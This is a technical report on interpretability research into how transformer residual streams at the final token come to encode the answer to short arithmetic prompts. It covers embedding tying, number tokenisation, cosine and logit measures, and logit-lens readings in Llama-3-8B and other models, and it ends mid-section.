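# How transformer residual streams represent the answer token during short arithmetic prompts

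## Background: the residual stream, the final position and number tokens

A transformer language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a run of digits. For each input token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, and each layer changes this vector only by adding another vector to it. This report covers the residual stream at the last token of short arithmetic prompts such as "42+35=". That vector starts with no information about 42 or 35, but the model produces "77" from it after the last layer. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute their outputs, like this case because the right answer is never in dispute and they can generate thousands of prompts that differ only in their numbers.

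### One prompt through the model

Much of the work uses Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its dimensions as 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position, and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Its tokenizer splits "42+35=" into the tokens "42", "+", "35" and "=", and adds a special start-of-text token in front. The embedding matrix has one row of 4,096 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The row for "42" is that token's input embedding, which is the initial value of the residual stream at that position.

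The 32 layers, or blocks, then act in order. Each has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). With h(l) for the state at one position as it enters block l, the update is

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the output of attention and m(l) the output of the MLP, which takes h(l) + a(l) as its input. Both parts work on a normalised copy of the state, but their results go into the state itself. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running total as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and a layer can affect a later one only by what it adds. In Llama-3-8B the last state at any position is therefore a sum of 65 vectors, namely the input embedding, 32 attention outputs and 32 MLP outputs. What one layer has written stays there unless a later layer writes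 something that cancels it.

After the last block comes the readout. A final normalisation divides the state by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The unembedding matrix holds a second row of 4,096 numbers for every token, the token's output vector u(t), and the token's score, or logit, is a dot product:

z(t) = u(t) · norm(h(L))

where L is the number of blocks. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(v)), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. If the model always emits the likeliest token, it answers "77" exactly when the logit of "77" is the largest of the 128,000. Only differences between logits matter: a lead of 2 over "78" makes "77" about 7.4 times as probable. And because a dot product distributes over a sum, the logit is itself a sum of what the embedding and each layer contributed,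 a decomposition that Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, write out in full.

The model does all this at every position in parallel, and it uses the last state at each position to predict the next token. It uses the last state at "+" to predict what follows "42+", and only the last state at "=" to predict what follows the whole prompt. The last states at the other positions therefore play no part in choosing the answer, so whatever the earlier tokens contribute has to reach the final position before the model computes the last state there.

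Information from earlier tokens can reach the "=" position only through attention. An MLP applies the same function to each position separately, so the MLP at "=" never has the state at "42" as input. An attention head, one of the 32 parallel units in each attention part, forms a weighted sum over the positions up to and including its own. Its output at "=" is Σ A(j) · W_O W_V x(j), where x(j) is the normalised state at position j and A(j) is the weight the head gives that position. The matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head copies from each position and the direction in which it writes the result. Elhage and colleagues describe a model with no layers, which can predict the next token only from the current one. Adding only MLPs to that model would not help it with arithmetic, because it would still give the same probabilities after "=" for "42+35=" as for "10+10=".

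Attention also lets each position receive information only from itself and earlier positions, so the state at "42" cannot depend on "35", but the state at "35" can depend on both operands. A model could therefore compute the sum at "35" and use attention to carry the result to "=". However, *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3-8B does about as well on three-operand sums when the earlier positions cannot receive information from one another, which suggests that the model does not depend on doing the addition at those positions.

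The final position may be the equals sign or a space, depending on the prompt. Mamidanna and colleagues use one template that ends in "=" and another that ends in a space, which is its own token. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, also ends each prompt with a space so that the answer starts on a new token. When a prompt ends in a space, the vector of interest is the one at that space.

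### Input embeddings and output vectors

Every token has two vectors, one that represents it as input and one that the model uses to score it as the next token. The two are not necessarily similar. Elhage and colleagues warn against reading the unembedding matrix as the inverse of the embedding matrix, because the product of the two matrices, with no layers between them, tends to encode which tokens often follow which, and a token seldom follows itself.

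Measurements support this warning. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared each token's input and output vectors in models that learn them separately. The mean cosine similarity was 0.012 in a version of OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B, so the two vectors are roughly at right angles on average. Even the best linear map from one set to the other raised the OLMo-1B figure only to 0.574. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports the same near-orthogonality in several other models. In such a model, a copy of the input embedding of "77" in the state does not by itself give "77" a high logit; some layer must first convert it.

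Other models tie the two matrices, so a token's input embedding is also its output vector. Tying saves parameters, and small models do it more often than large ones. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists tied matrices for sizes up to 3B and untied ones from 7B upwards. Lopardo and colleagues report that the later Qwen3 models are tied up to 4B and untied from 8B. They also list GPT-2 and Gemma as tied, and Llama 3 and Pythia as untied. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) notes that Llama-3.2, a later and smaller release, ties its matrices. The name of a model family is therefore not enough to tell whether a particular model's matrices are tied.

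In a tied model, the state at "=" in an arithmetic prompt enters the first block as the output vector of "=", up to a scale factor. Its dot product with that vector is large and positive, so a direct readout at this depth is likely to favour "=", and the layers have to move the state away from that vector. An untied model does not have this built-in overlap. The shared matrix in a tied model also resembles an untied model's output matrix more than its input matrix. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B and found that, after a linear fit, the tied matrix had a mean cosine of 0.719 with the untied output vectors and 0.525 with the untied input embeddings. The two OLMo runs used different versions of the training data, but comparing GPT-Neo-2.7B (tied) with Pythia-2.8B (untied) showed the same pattern. They attribute it to the error signal from the output side being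 much stronger early in training. When they scaled up the signal from the input side, the bias toward the output side shrank.

### Number tokens and the answer token

What to look for at the final position depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) traces how these methods have changed. GPT-3 used byte pair encoding, which builds tokens from frequent character sequences, and gave digits no special treatment, so 710 may have its own token while 711 is split into two. GPT-J, which appears in several arithmetic studies, works the same way. The first two Llama generations and Mistral gave each digit its own token. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 introduced a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and split longer numbers into groups of three from the left.

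Llama 3 took most of its vocabulary from OpenAI's tiktoken tokenizer and follows the three-digit scheme. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) contrasts Llama 3 and OpenAI's recent open models with the Qwen models, which split numbers into single digits. A table in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) shows that 9, 10, 99 and 100 each take one token in Llama 3, while Gemma and Qwen split them into one token per digit.

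In Llama-3 the answer token for "42+35=" is "77", the whole sum. In Qwen or Gemma it is "7", the leading digit, and the model predicts the second digit in another forward pass, with the first "7" at the new final position. For these models "42+36=" is a better test prompt, because both digits of 77 are the same and a high score for "7" would not show which one the state represents. A state that favours "77" in Llama-3 identifies one number among about a thousand, while a state that favours "7" in Qwen is consistent with 7, any sum in the seventies and any sum in the seven hundreds. The answer token's rank or probability therefore does not mean the same thing in the two cases.

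In Llama-3, the answer token holds the whole sum only up to 999. *IGC* (2025) found that the Llama 3.1 8B tokenizer always groups digits in threes from the left. The sum 640+480 = 1120 therefore becomes "112" followed by "0", and the correct first token is about a tenth of the sum. Most studies keep their sums below 1,000 for this reason. Yan (2026) states that every integer from 0 to 1,000 is a single token, which conflicts with the three-digit rule at 1,000 but does not affect those experiments, since their sums run from 200 to 999.

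Even when a model has to predict only the leading digit of a sum, that digit can depend on every digit of both operands. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) gives the example 147+255 = 402. Llama-3 has to produce "402" in one step, while Gemma and Mistral have to produce only "4". The hundreds digits add up to 3, and the 4 comes from a carry that starts in the units (7+5 = 12) and passes through the tens (4+5+1 = 10) to the hundreds. A model that generates digits from left to right therefore needs the carry before it has written the lower digits of the answer.

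Baeumel and colleagues argue that the single-digit models estimate the carry from the next column alone. This works unless the digits in that column add up to exactly 9, in which case the carry depends on the column after it and the model has to guess. Their calculation treats the 19 possible column sums as equally likely and predicts 97.4% accuracy on the first digit, which is close to the 97.1% they measured for Gemma but further from Mistral's 94.6%. However, two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, not one in nineteen. Correcting for this lowers the prediction to 95%, so the agreement with Gemma is weaker than it looks. Better evidence comes from their separate test sets for different carry patterns, in which errors on the leading digit are concentrated in the cases where the tens digits add up to 9.

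Because models make mistakes, "the answer token" can also mean either the correct token or the one the model produces. The distinction hardly matters for Llama-3-8B on two-operand addition, where Mamidanna and colleagues measured 96.2% accuracy. It matters much more for GPT-J, which is 55.9% accurate on the same task, so the two tokens differ on nearly half of the prompts. Unless a study first drops the prompts that GPT-J gets wrong, following only the correct token through the layers mixes cases where the state ends near that token with cases where it ends elsewhere.

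### Decodable, aligned, used

A statement like "the model has the answer by layer 20" can mean at least three different things, each with its own kind of evidence.

The answer is decodable if someone who has only the state at the final position can work out the sum from it. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple classifier or regressor trained on many states labelled with their sums. A successful probe shows that the state contains the information in some form, but not that the model has done the addition. Suppose the state contained a·p + b·q, where a and b are the operands and p and q are fixed, independent directions. A linear probe could then return a+b exactly, even though the model had only stored the two operands and the probe had added them.

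A stronger claim is that the state is aligned with the answer token's output vector, so that the model's own readout, applied at that depth, would score "77" above the alternatives. The evidence for this comes from dot products between intermediate states and rows of the unembedding matrix. If the states are aligned this way across many prompts, the answer is also decodable, because the unembedding matrix can serve as the decoder. But the answer can be decodable without being aligned, since a 4,096-dimensional space has ample room for directions that identify every sum perfectly and are orthogonal to the output vectors of all number tokens.

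Testing the remaining claim, that the model uses this content to produce its answer, requires an intervention. This means changing the state, running the remaining layers, and checking whether the answer changes to match. Probes and dot products cannot establish the claim, because later layers may cancel the content they detect or leave it unused. The last state is an exception, where alignment and use are the same because only the readout follows.

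In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct that identified the sum with nearly perfect accuracy from about layer 19. The unembedding matrix first ranked the correct token at the top only between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30. The gap is real, but its size is somewhat hard to judge because the probes' options were sums in a narrow band, such as 500 to 509, while the unembedding matrix ranks the whole vocabulary. Ordinary text shows a similar gap. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) fitted a correcting map at each layer of Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models. With these maps, the model's final prediction already ranked first about 20% of the time after the first layer, at depths where the uncorrected readout recovered almost none of these tokens.

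The state at the final position can also determine the model's answer before the answer can be read directly from that state. Yan (2026) replaced this state in one prompt with the corresponding state from another. When the replacement was made at layer 17 or later, the model gave the second prompt's sum every time. In the Instruct version of the same model, direct readout becomes reliable only several layers after that. The result shows that the final position's state determines the answer from layer 17 onwards, but not whether that state already contains the sum or still contains operands that the model has yet to add.

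### Layer numbers

The meaning of "layer 17" varies between papers. Mamidanna and colleagues count blocks from 0, while Yan (2026) counts them from 1, so Yan's layer 17 is the output of the seventeenth block. Yan (2025) starts the layer index at 0 but also assigns 0 to the input embeddings, so its layer numbers are uncertain by one. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports 33 layers for Llama-3-8B, presumably the 32 blocks plus the embeddings.

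A difference of one block can decide whether two results agree. Mamidanna and colleagues found that for sums of three numbers, Llama-3-8B needs attention from the final position to the others only in blocks 15 and 16. Yan (2026) switched off attention from a given layer through the last one and looked for the earliest starting layer at which this does no harm. The paper's text gives layer 17, but its table gives layer 18, with accuracy near zero when the ablation starts one layer earlier. If the table is right, attention last matters in Yan's layer 17, which is block 16 when counting from 0, and the two studies agree.

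From here on, block numbers start at 0 and appear with the model's total, so block 16 of 32 is the seventeenth block of Llama-3-8B. The state h(l) enters block l, so h(0) is the input embedding and, in a 32-block model, h(32) goes to the final normalisation. Where a paper's numbering is unclear, its block numbers are given as printed and may be off by one. The total matters because larger models don't always have more blocks. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 blocks and Qwen2.5-7B has only 28, so block 20 is a little past the middle of the 3B model and almost three quarters of the way through the 7B model.

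## Measuring alignment with the answer token's output vector

There are several ways to express how closely a state h points towards the output vector u(t) of an answer token t, and they can disagree about the same state. The dot product, h · u(t), grows with the length of either vector. Cosine similarity divides both lengths out:

cos(h, u(t)) = h · u(t) / (‖h‖ ‖u(t)‖)

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The cosine depends only on the angle between the vectors: it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Doubling h doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the cosine stays the same. This helps when comparing layers, because states tend to get longer with depth, and a dot product can then rise even though the direction of the state has not changed.

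### From the cosine to the logit

The model's own score, the logit, lies between these two measures. The root mean square in the final normalisation equals ‖h‖/√d for a state of d dimensions. If g is the vector of the normalisation's learned weights, or gains, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, the logit is the dot product of u(t) with g ⊙ h, divided by ‖h‖/√d. Multiplying the entries of u(t) by the gains instead gives the same result. With w(t) = g ⊙ u(t), and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

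z(t) = √d ‖w(t)‖ cos(h, w(t))

So the logit depends on the length of the token's vector and on the angle between the state and w(t), rather than u(t). The length of the state has no effect. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models normalise in this way. GPT-2 and other older models use layer normalisation, which first subtracts the mean of the state's entries.

The other common measures are all based on the logit. The logit difference compares the answer token's logit with that of one alternative token. Ferrando and colleagues call this alternative a foil, and use the difference to study why GPT-2 predicts "has" rather than "have" in a sentence.

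| Measure | Formula | Length of h matters | Length of u(t) matters | Gain matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | h · u(t) / (‖h‖ ‖u(t)‖) | no | no | no |
| Dot product | h · u(t) | yes | yes | no |
| Logit | √d ‖w(t)‖ cos(h, w(t)) | no | yes | yes |
| Logit difference | z(t) − z(v) for a rival v | no | yes | yes |
| Rank | 1 + number of tokens v with z(v) > z(t) | no | yes | yes |
| Probability | exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(v)) | no | yes | yes |

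The answer token's rank changes only when its logit passes another token's, so rank can jump from 40 to 1 in a single layer while the logit rises smoothly. The token's probability barely changes until its logit is close to the highest. The difference between the answer token's logit and another token's avoids both problems, but it depends on which token is chosen for comparison.

A small cosine can produce a large logit because of the factor √d, which is 64 in Llama-3-8B. Suppose every w(t) had length 1 (chosen to simplify the arithmetic), and a state had a cosine of 0.3 with w(77) and about 0 with the vectors of the other 128,000 tokens. The logit of "77" would be 19.2 and its probability about 99.9%, although the angle between the state and w(77) would be about 73°.

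### A worked example

Take a model with three dimensions, a gain of 1 in each, and four tokens with these output vectors:

u(76) = (10, 0, 0), u(77) = (0, 10, 0), u(78) = (−10, 0, 0), u(79) = (0, −10, 0)

For a prompt whose sum is 77, let the state halfway through the model be (0.4, 0.2, 5). A later layer adds (−0.4, 0.8, 0), which makes the final state (0, 1, 5). The last row of the table shows the same final state after a rotation.

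| State | Cosine with u(77) | Logit of "77" | Best rival | Rank of "77" | Probability of "77" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway: (0.4, 0.2, 5) | 0.04 | 0.69 | "76", 1.38 | 2 | 30% |
| Final: (0, 1, 5) | 0.20 | 3.40 | "76" and "78", 0 | 1 | 94% |
| Final, rotated: (−1, 0, 5) | 0 | 0 | "78", 3.40 | 2 (tied) | 3% |

The final state gives "77" a probability of 94%, yet it lies 79° away from that token's output vector. Most of the state's length is along the third axis, where all four output vectors have a component of zero. That part of the state shrinks every cosine but does not change the ranking of the tokens.

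The gain alone can change the order of the tokens' logits. If the gain on the first dimension were 0.25 instead of 1, the logit of "76" would fall to a quarter of its value, and "77" would already rank first at the halfway state. The cosine between that state and u(77) would still be 0.04.

Suppose four prompts, one for each answer, have final states (1, 0, 5), (0, 1, 5), (−1, 0, 5) and (0, −1, 5). A quarter turn about the third axis changes each state from (x, y, z) to (−y, x, z). A linear probe can still identify every answer, because it only has to undo the turn before applying the output vectors. But each state now has a cosine of 0 with its own answer's output vector, and the direct readout is wrong for every prompt. It gives the next number up, such as "78" when the answer is 77, with 79 wrapping round to 76.

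A low cosine therefore does not show that the answer is missing from a state. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports that linear probes extract the correct answer at the final position from layer 16 onwards, but this does not show that the state points towards the answer's output vector at those layers.

A high cosine is not conclusive either. For example, a state might have a cosine of 0.8 with the answer's output vector, which has length 10, and 0.6 with a rival token's, which has length 15. With equal gains, the two logits are in the ratio 8 to 9, so the rival ranks higher. Even when the answer ranks first at a middle layer, later layers can change the result.

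### What cosine to expect by chance

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost at right angles. If we rotate the space so that one of them lies along the first axis, the cosine of the angle between them is the first coordinate of the other's unit vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square is 1/d on average. Since the cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative, it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. That is about 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3-8B and 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2.

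In Llama-3-8B, a cosine of 0.05 is more than three standard deviations from zero for random vectors, although the angle is still 87°. However, the highest of 128,000 independent random cosines would be about 0.07, so searching the whole vocabulary for the token closest to a state will produce a match of about that size even if the state is random. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) warns that angles near 90° are easy to overinterpret in high dimensions, and compares the effect of a rotation with the effects of random rotations of the same size.

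The random baseline fails when the vectors share directions, as those in trained models do. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared last-token states from different prompts. The average cosine was around 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and around 0.8 in a Pythia model, with little change across layers. States this similar must share a large component, so any output vector that partly points along it will have a non-zero cosine with nearly every state, whatever the prompt.

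Output vectors can also have a common part. Each can be written as u(t) = ū + u′(t), where ū is the average output vector over the vocabulary. ū adds the same amount to every logit, so it cancels in the softmax but not in the cosine. If it gave a state a cosine of 0.1 with every token, that would be six standard deviations above the random baseline, even though it would not make any token more likely than another. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) subtracts the average before measuring how much each component contributes to a logit. Subtracting it does not remove directions that only number tokens share. After "42+35=" a model can predict that some number comes next before it has computed which one, and the state may then point towards all the number tokens at once.

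Comparing the correct sum with other numbers tests whether the alignment is specific to the answer, and the nearest numbers make the strictest test. Suppose, for illustration, that the output vectors u(77) and u(78) have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.8 with each other. If a state consists of a multiple of u(77) plus a component orthogonal to both vectors, a cosine of 0.30 with u(77) implies a cosine of 0.24 with u(78). A state that represents only "somewhere in the high seventies" may have much the same cosine with both. The state's component along u(77) − u(78) distinguishes the two answers, and the logit difference between the two tokens measures that component once the gain is included. Circular number features, which a later section covers, may also make 67 and 87 hard to distinguish from 77.

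*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests how high the baseline cosine can be on arithmetic prompts. It compares the activations of selected MLP neurons on pairs of additions that share a digit calculation, such as 154+635 and 137+611, which both have 1+6 in the hundreds. In layer 15, the average cosine was 0.84 for pairs with the same units calculation and 0.72 for random pairs, so most of the similarity did not come from the shared digits. In layer 18, the averages were 0.73 and 0.54. These cosines are between activations inside the MLP, and do not measure whether the residual stream state points towards an output vector.

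The last input token is another source of similarity. *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) tests whether an early state is closer to its own final state than to the final states of 39 other contexts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 36% of the alternatives were still competitive at the first layer when the contexts ended in the same token, compared with 6% when they ended in different tokens. Removing the input token's embedding direction did not eliminate the preference for the state's own final state, so the wider context also contributes. Arithmetic prompts built from one template all end in the same token, so the states of other sums are a natural control.

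### Splitting the logit among layers

The last state is the sum of the input embedding h(0), the attention outputs a(l) and the MLP outputs m(l), so the answer's logit splits into one amount for each of them. With σ for the root mean square of the last state,

z(t) = w(t) · h(0)/σ + Σ w(t) · a(l)/σ + Σ w(t) · m(l)/σ

This is direct logit attribution, and its terms can be split further. Ferrando and colleagues divide each attention output by source position, which in "42+35=" would give one term for attention to "42" and another for attention to "35". Their equations leave out the final normalisation, so applying them to Llama-3 requires adding the gain and σ. An MLP output can also be divided by neuron, since each neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation. Subtracting each component's term for "78" from its term for the correct sum, "77", shows how much that component raises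 the logit of "77" relative to "78".

In the worked example, the halfway state accounts for 0.68 of the final logit of 3.40 and the later layer for 2.72. These attributions are exact for that run, but they don't predict what would happen if a component were removed, because they use the σ of the final state, which depends on everything in the sum. For example, if one earlier layer had contributed (0, 0, 4) of the final state (0, 1, 5), its attribution would be zero for all four tokens. Yet without that contribution the state would be (0, 1, 1), σ would fall from 2.94 to 0.82, and the logit of "77" would rise from 3.40 to 12.2.

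This measure also counts only what a component adds directly along the output vector. Attention that carries "42" to the final position may add nothing to the logit of "77", even though the later MLPs could not produce the sum without it.

Large contributions can also be misleading, because they often cancel. Oskin added up the positive and negative contributions to the predicted token's logit in 18 models. The negative contributions totaled a median of seven times the net, so a net of 10 would come from about 80 up and 70 down. In the paper's main 12-block model, 53 neurons and attention channels were enough to account for 90% of the net, but counting by the absolute size of contributions gave thousands of components or more. These predictions come from ordinary text, but the same cancellation could make a layer look important on an arithmetic prompt when another layer removes what it adds.

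### Measured geometry from layer to layer

No published study appears to measure the cosine between the final position's state and the answer token's output vector at each layer on prompts like "42+35=". Several studies from 2026 measure related quantities, mostly on ordinary text.

Lombardo and colleagues studied eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They found the directions in which the correcting map fitted at each layer changes the state most, and compared these directions between neighbouring layers. The similarity rises, levels off and then falls, which divides the model into three phases that cover, on average, 20%, 59% and 21% of its depth. The table gives the share of positions at which the uncorrected readout already ranks the model's final prediction first.

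| Phase | Average share of depth | Final prediction ranks first in the direct readout |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | about 1% |
| Middle | 59% | about 3–10% |
| Late | 21% | about 30–50% |

The directions in this study are those in which a state needs the most correction, and they may not hold the most information about the next token. The readout figures are easier to interpret, and they show that alignment develops late. The last fifth of Llama-3-8B would be its final six or seven blocks, which fall within the range where Yan found that the correct sum first ranked highest in the Instruct version. This comparison is rough because the study did not include Llama, and the late phase took up a nearly constant number of blocks in models of different depths rather than a fixed fraction.

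Lombardo and colleagues also found that each layer's update is nearly perpendicular to the state it adds to. A large enough update can still turn the state considerably. For example, adding a perpendicular vector of equal length turns the state by 45°. In the late phase, updates grew to as much as ten times their earlier size, and MLPs contributed more to them than attention did.

Oskin measured attention and MLP outputs separately in 12-block models of GPT-2 size, trained on web text. The method applies the final normalisation and unembedding matrix to each layer's output, then measures the angle between the resulting logits and the model's final logits, so it compares scores for the whole vocabulary rather than for one token. In the five training runs that converged, attention outputs stayed between 75° and 96° from the final logits at every layer. MLP outputs stayed near 85° for most layers,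 then moved to about 55° over the last four. The final prediction became the top-ranked token, and remained so, from layer 9.2 on average. At 39% of positions, this happened only at the last layer.

In the models Oskin tested, the late layers mostly add new material that points towards the prediction, rather than rotating an answer that was already complete in another direction (the reverse of the worked example). Oskin fitted the best single rotation from the states before the late change to the states after it. This rotation explained only 38% of the change, and the states also became 1.74 times as long, which no rotation can do. Whether the late layers do the same for sums in Llama-3-8B is unknown.

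In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, which are closer to the models used for arithmetic. For their geometric analysis, they took pairs of Wikipedia passages and measured the angle between their states and the difference between the model's next-token distributions for them. When the states belonged to different tokens, the two quantities were unrelated in the early layers and became positively correlated in roughly the last third. Straight-line distance, which also depends on the states' lengths, showed no stable relationship with the predictions.

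Their interventions used 144 arithmetic prompts about which month comes a given number of months after another. Turning the final position's state towards the average direction for a different answer shifted the prediction in the late layers, while changing only its length had no effect at any layer. They suggest that length acts like a temperature setting, which makes the output distribution sharper or flatter without reordering it. That account leaves out the final normalisation, which in these three models prevents any rescaling of the last state from changing the logits, so length could not have had an effect at that point. Changing the length at earlier layers could have had an effect, because later layers would add vectors of the same size to a longer or shorter state.

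Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, kept the answer fixed while changing the wording of the question. The main set has 224 prompts, made from 14 questions (four of them arithmetic), each in 16 versions that differ in phrasing, instructions and added clutter. For each prompt, Guda took the output vector of the token the model finally predicts and used it as a fixed reference at every layer. Across ten instruction-tuned models, this vector was on average 83.8° from the main axes along which the residual stream states differ between prompts. At the last layer, the angle fell to about 73°.

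Guda concludes that models keep most of the variation between prompts away from the readout. The average angle of 83.8° is weak evidence for this. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions lies about 87° from the space spanned by any 12 axes, so 83.8° is closer than chance unless the measurement used several dozen axes. The angle falls to 73° at the last layer, which is much closer than chance and agrees with the late alignment in the other studies.

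Guda also tested whether directions far from the predicted token's output vector matter. Scrambling them at an early layer changed the output distribution by an average of 2.8 nats, a unit for how much two distributions differ. Scrambling the few directions that vary most between prompts changed it by about 0.05 nats. This shows that the model depends on parts of the state that a cosine with the output vector would miss. The first group contains over 99% of the dimensions, so the comparison does not show that any one of them matters more than a direction in the second group.

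The models answer these prompts with "Yes" or "No", "True" or "False", or a letter, never with a number, and the results combine arithmetic with logic, facts and language. For "Is 2 + 2 equal to 4?" the final state has to favour "Yes", and the angle between that state and the output vector for "Yes" does not show whether the state also points towards "4".

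## Reading intermediate layers with the logit lens

The logit lens shows which token a model would predict if it stopped after a given layer. Researchers apply the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the residual stream at that layer. The method needs no training, and much of the published evidence on at which layer a sum becomes readable at the final token position comes from it.

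### The procedure

To apply the lens to "42+35=", run the prompt through the model once and save the state at the final position after each block. Then apply the readout to each saved state. With w(t) again standing for the output vector multiplied by the gains, and σ(l) for the root mean square of h(l), the lens logit is

z_l(t) = w(t) · h(l) / σ(l)

The researcher records the rank or probability of "77" for every saved state. The resulting curve ends at the token's rank or probability in the model's actual output, because the lens logits for the last state are the model's own logits.

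The lens logits are the scores the model would produce if all the remaining blocks added nothing. Write the last state as h(L) = h(l) + r(l), where r(l) is the sum of everything the remaining blocks add. The final logit is then

z(t) = w(t) · h(l)/σ(L) + w(t) · r(l)/σ(L)

and the lens leaves out the second term. It also divides by σ(l) instead of σ(L). This does not affect the ranking, since the factor is the same for every token, but it does affect the probabilities. Suppose σ(l) is a fifth of σ(L), as may happen when states get longer with depth. If h(l) contributes 1 more to the final logit of "77" than to that of "78", the lens shows a gap of 5, and makes "77" 148 times as probable as "78" instead of 2.7 times. A confident lens readout at an early layer may therefore come from a small contribution to the final logits.

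Direct logit attribution uses the same output vectors but applies them to a single component's output. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), attribution identifies which components write the answer, while the lens identifies where the answer becomes visible. Summing the attributions of the input embedding and every block before l gives w(t) · h(l)/σ(L), which ranks the tokens in the same order as the lens.

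### Origin and assumption

The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT*, a blog post about GPT-2 by the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist (2020). The post mainly uses the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 blocks, states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. GPT-2's tied matrix converts both the input embedding and the last state into tokens. When nostalgebraist applied the same matrix to the states in between, the results usually made sense.

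The readouts from the first few blocks were sometimes nonsense and sometimes simple guesses, such as a word of the right type, and the guesses improved with depth. After "model with 175", for example, the top token was "million" in the early readouts and a comma in the later ones, although the actual next word was "billion". The post compares each layer with the model's final prediction, not the true next token, so layers can count as converging even when that prediction is wrong.

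The readouts seldom looked like the input, even after the first block. However, nostalgebraist later noted that the input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is still fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,000. In a model with tied input and output embeddings, the built-in preference for "=" at the end of an arithmetic prompt may therefore fade quickly without disappearing.

The lens relies on intermediate states representing tokens in the same directions as the last state does. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could do the same computation while rotating its states between layers, and the lens would produce nothing sensible. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Each layer adds to the state, so the existing directions persist unless a layer changes them. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few large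 ones.

These reasons make shared directions likely but do not guarantee them. In a May 2021 note, nostalgebraist reports trying the lens on other models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, and using a decoder variant that "dramatically helps with interpreting some models". The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, covered in the next section, systematically correct for differences between layers.

### Llama-3-8B

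Mamidanna and colleagues applied the lens to Llama-3-8B on sums of three numbers between 0 and 100. They measured how often the correct token was among the three with the highest logits, and this share became high around block 24 of 32. Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results.

They also applied the unembedding matrix to the output of each attention head separately. Only two heads consistently ranked the correct answer in their top three: head 3 in block 26 and head 18 in block 28 (a figure caption in the appendix gives head 16 for block 28). The answer had already appeared in readouts taken after the MLPs of earlier blocks. They could not find an interpretable pattern in either head, both of which give most of their attention to the start-of-text token.

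The start-of-text token cannot supply the answer, because its state is the same for every prompt. Any difference between sums in these heads' output must come from the other positions, which have smaller weights. Mamidanna and colleagues repeated the analysis on a reduced version of the model and got similar readouts. In this version, the final position can receive information only from itself and the start-of-text token after block 16, so the two heads can get the answer only from the final position's own state. Since the answer is already visible there, the simplest explanation is that the heads copy it and write it more strongly along the output vector.

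Yan's results for the Instruct version of the model are compatible, under the stricter criterion that the correct token ranks first. This first happens between layers 23 and 31, and it happens at layer 30 in 45.4% of the 1,000 three-digit addition prompts, although the paper's analysis section places the peak at layer 28. A correct token usually enters the top three before it ranks first, so it makes sense that Mamidanna and colleagues found a high share somewhat earlier.

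### A model that can add and one that cannot

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) compared two models with very different arithmetic ability: GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model with 44 layers, and GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer model from nostalgebraist's post. The study used four sets of 500 prompts of the form "Please calculate 306 + 136 =". Numbers went up to 99 in the small sets and 520 in the large ones, because both tokenizers have a single token for every integer up to 520.

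| Model | Addition, small | Addition, large | Subtraction, small | Subtraction, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 97% | 79% | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-2 XL | 8% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Baeumel and colleagues read the residual stream at the final position twice in each layer, once after the attention block adds its output and once after the MLP adds its output. They count layers from 1, so their layer 44 is the last block of GPT-NeoX-20B.

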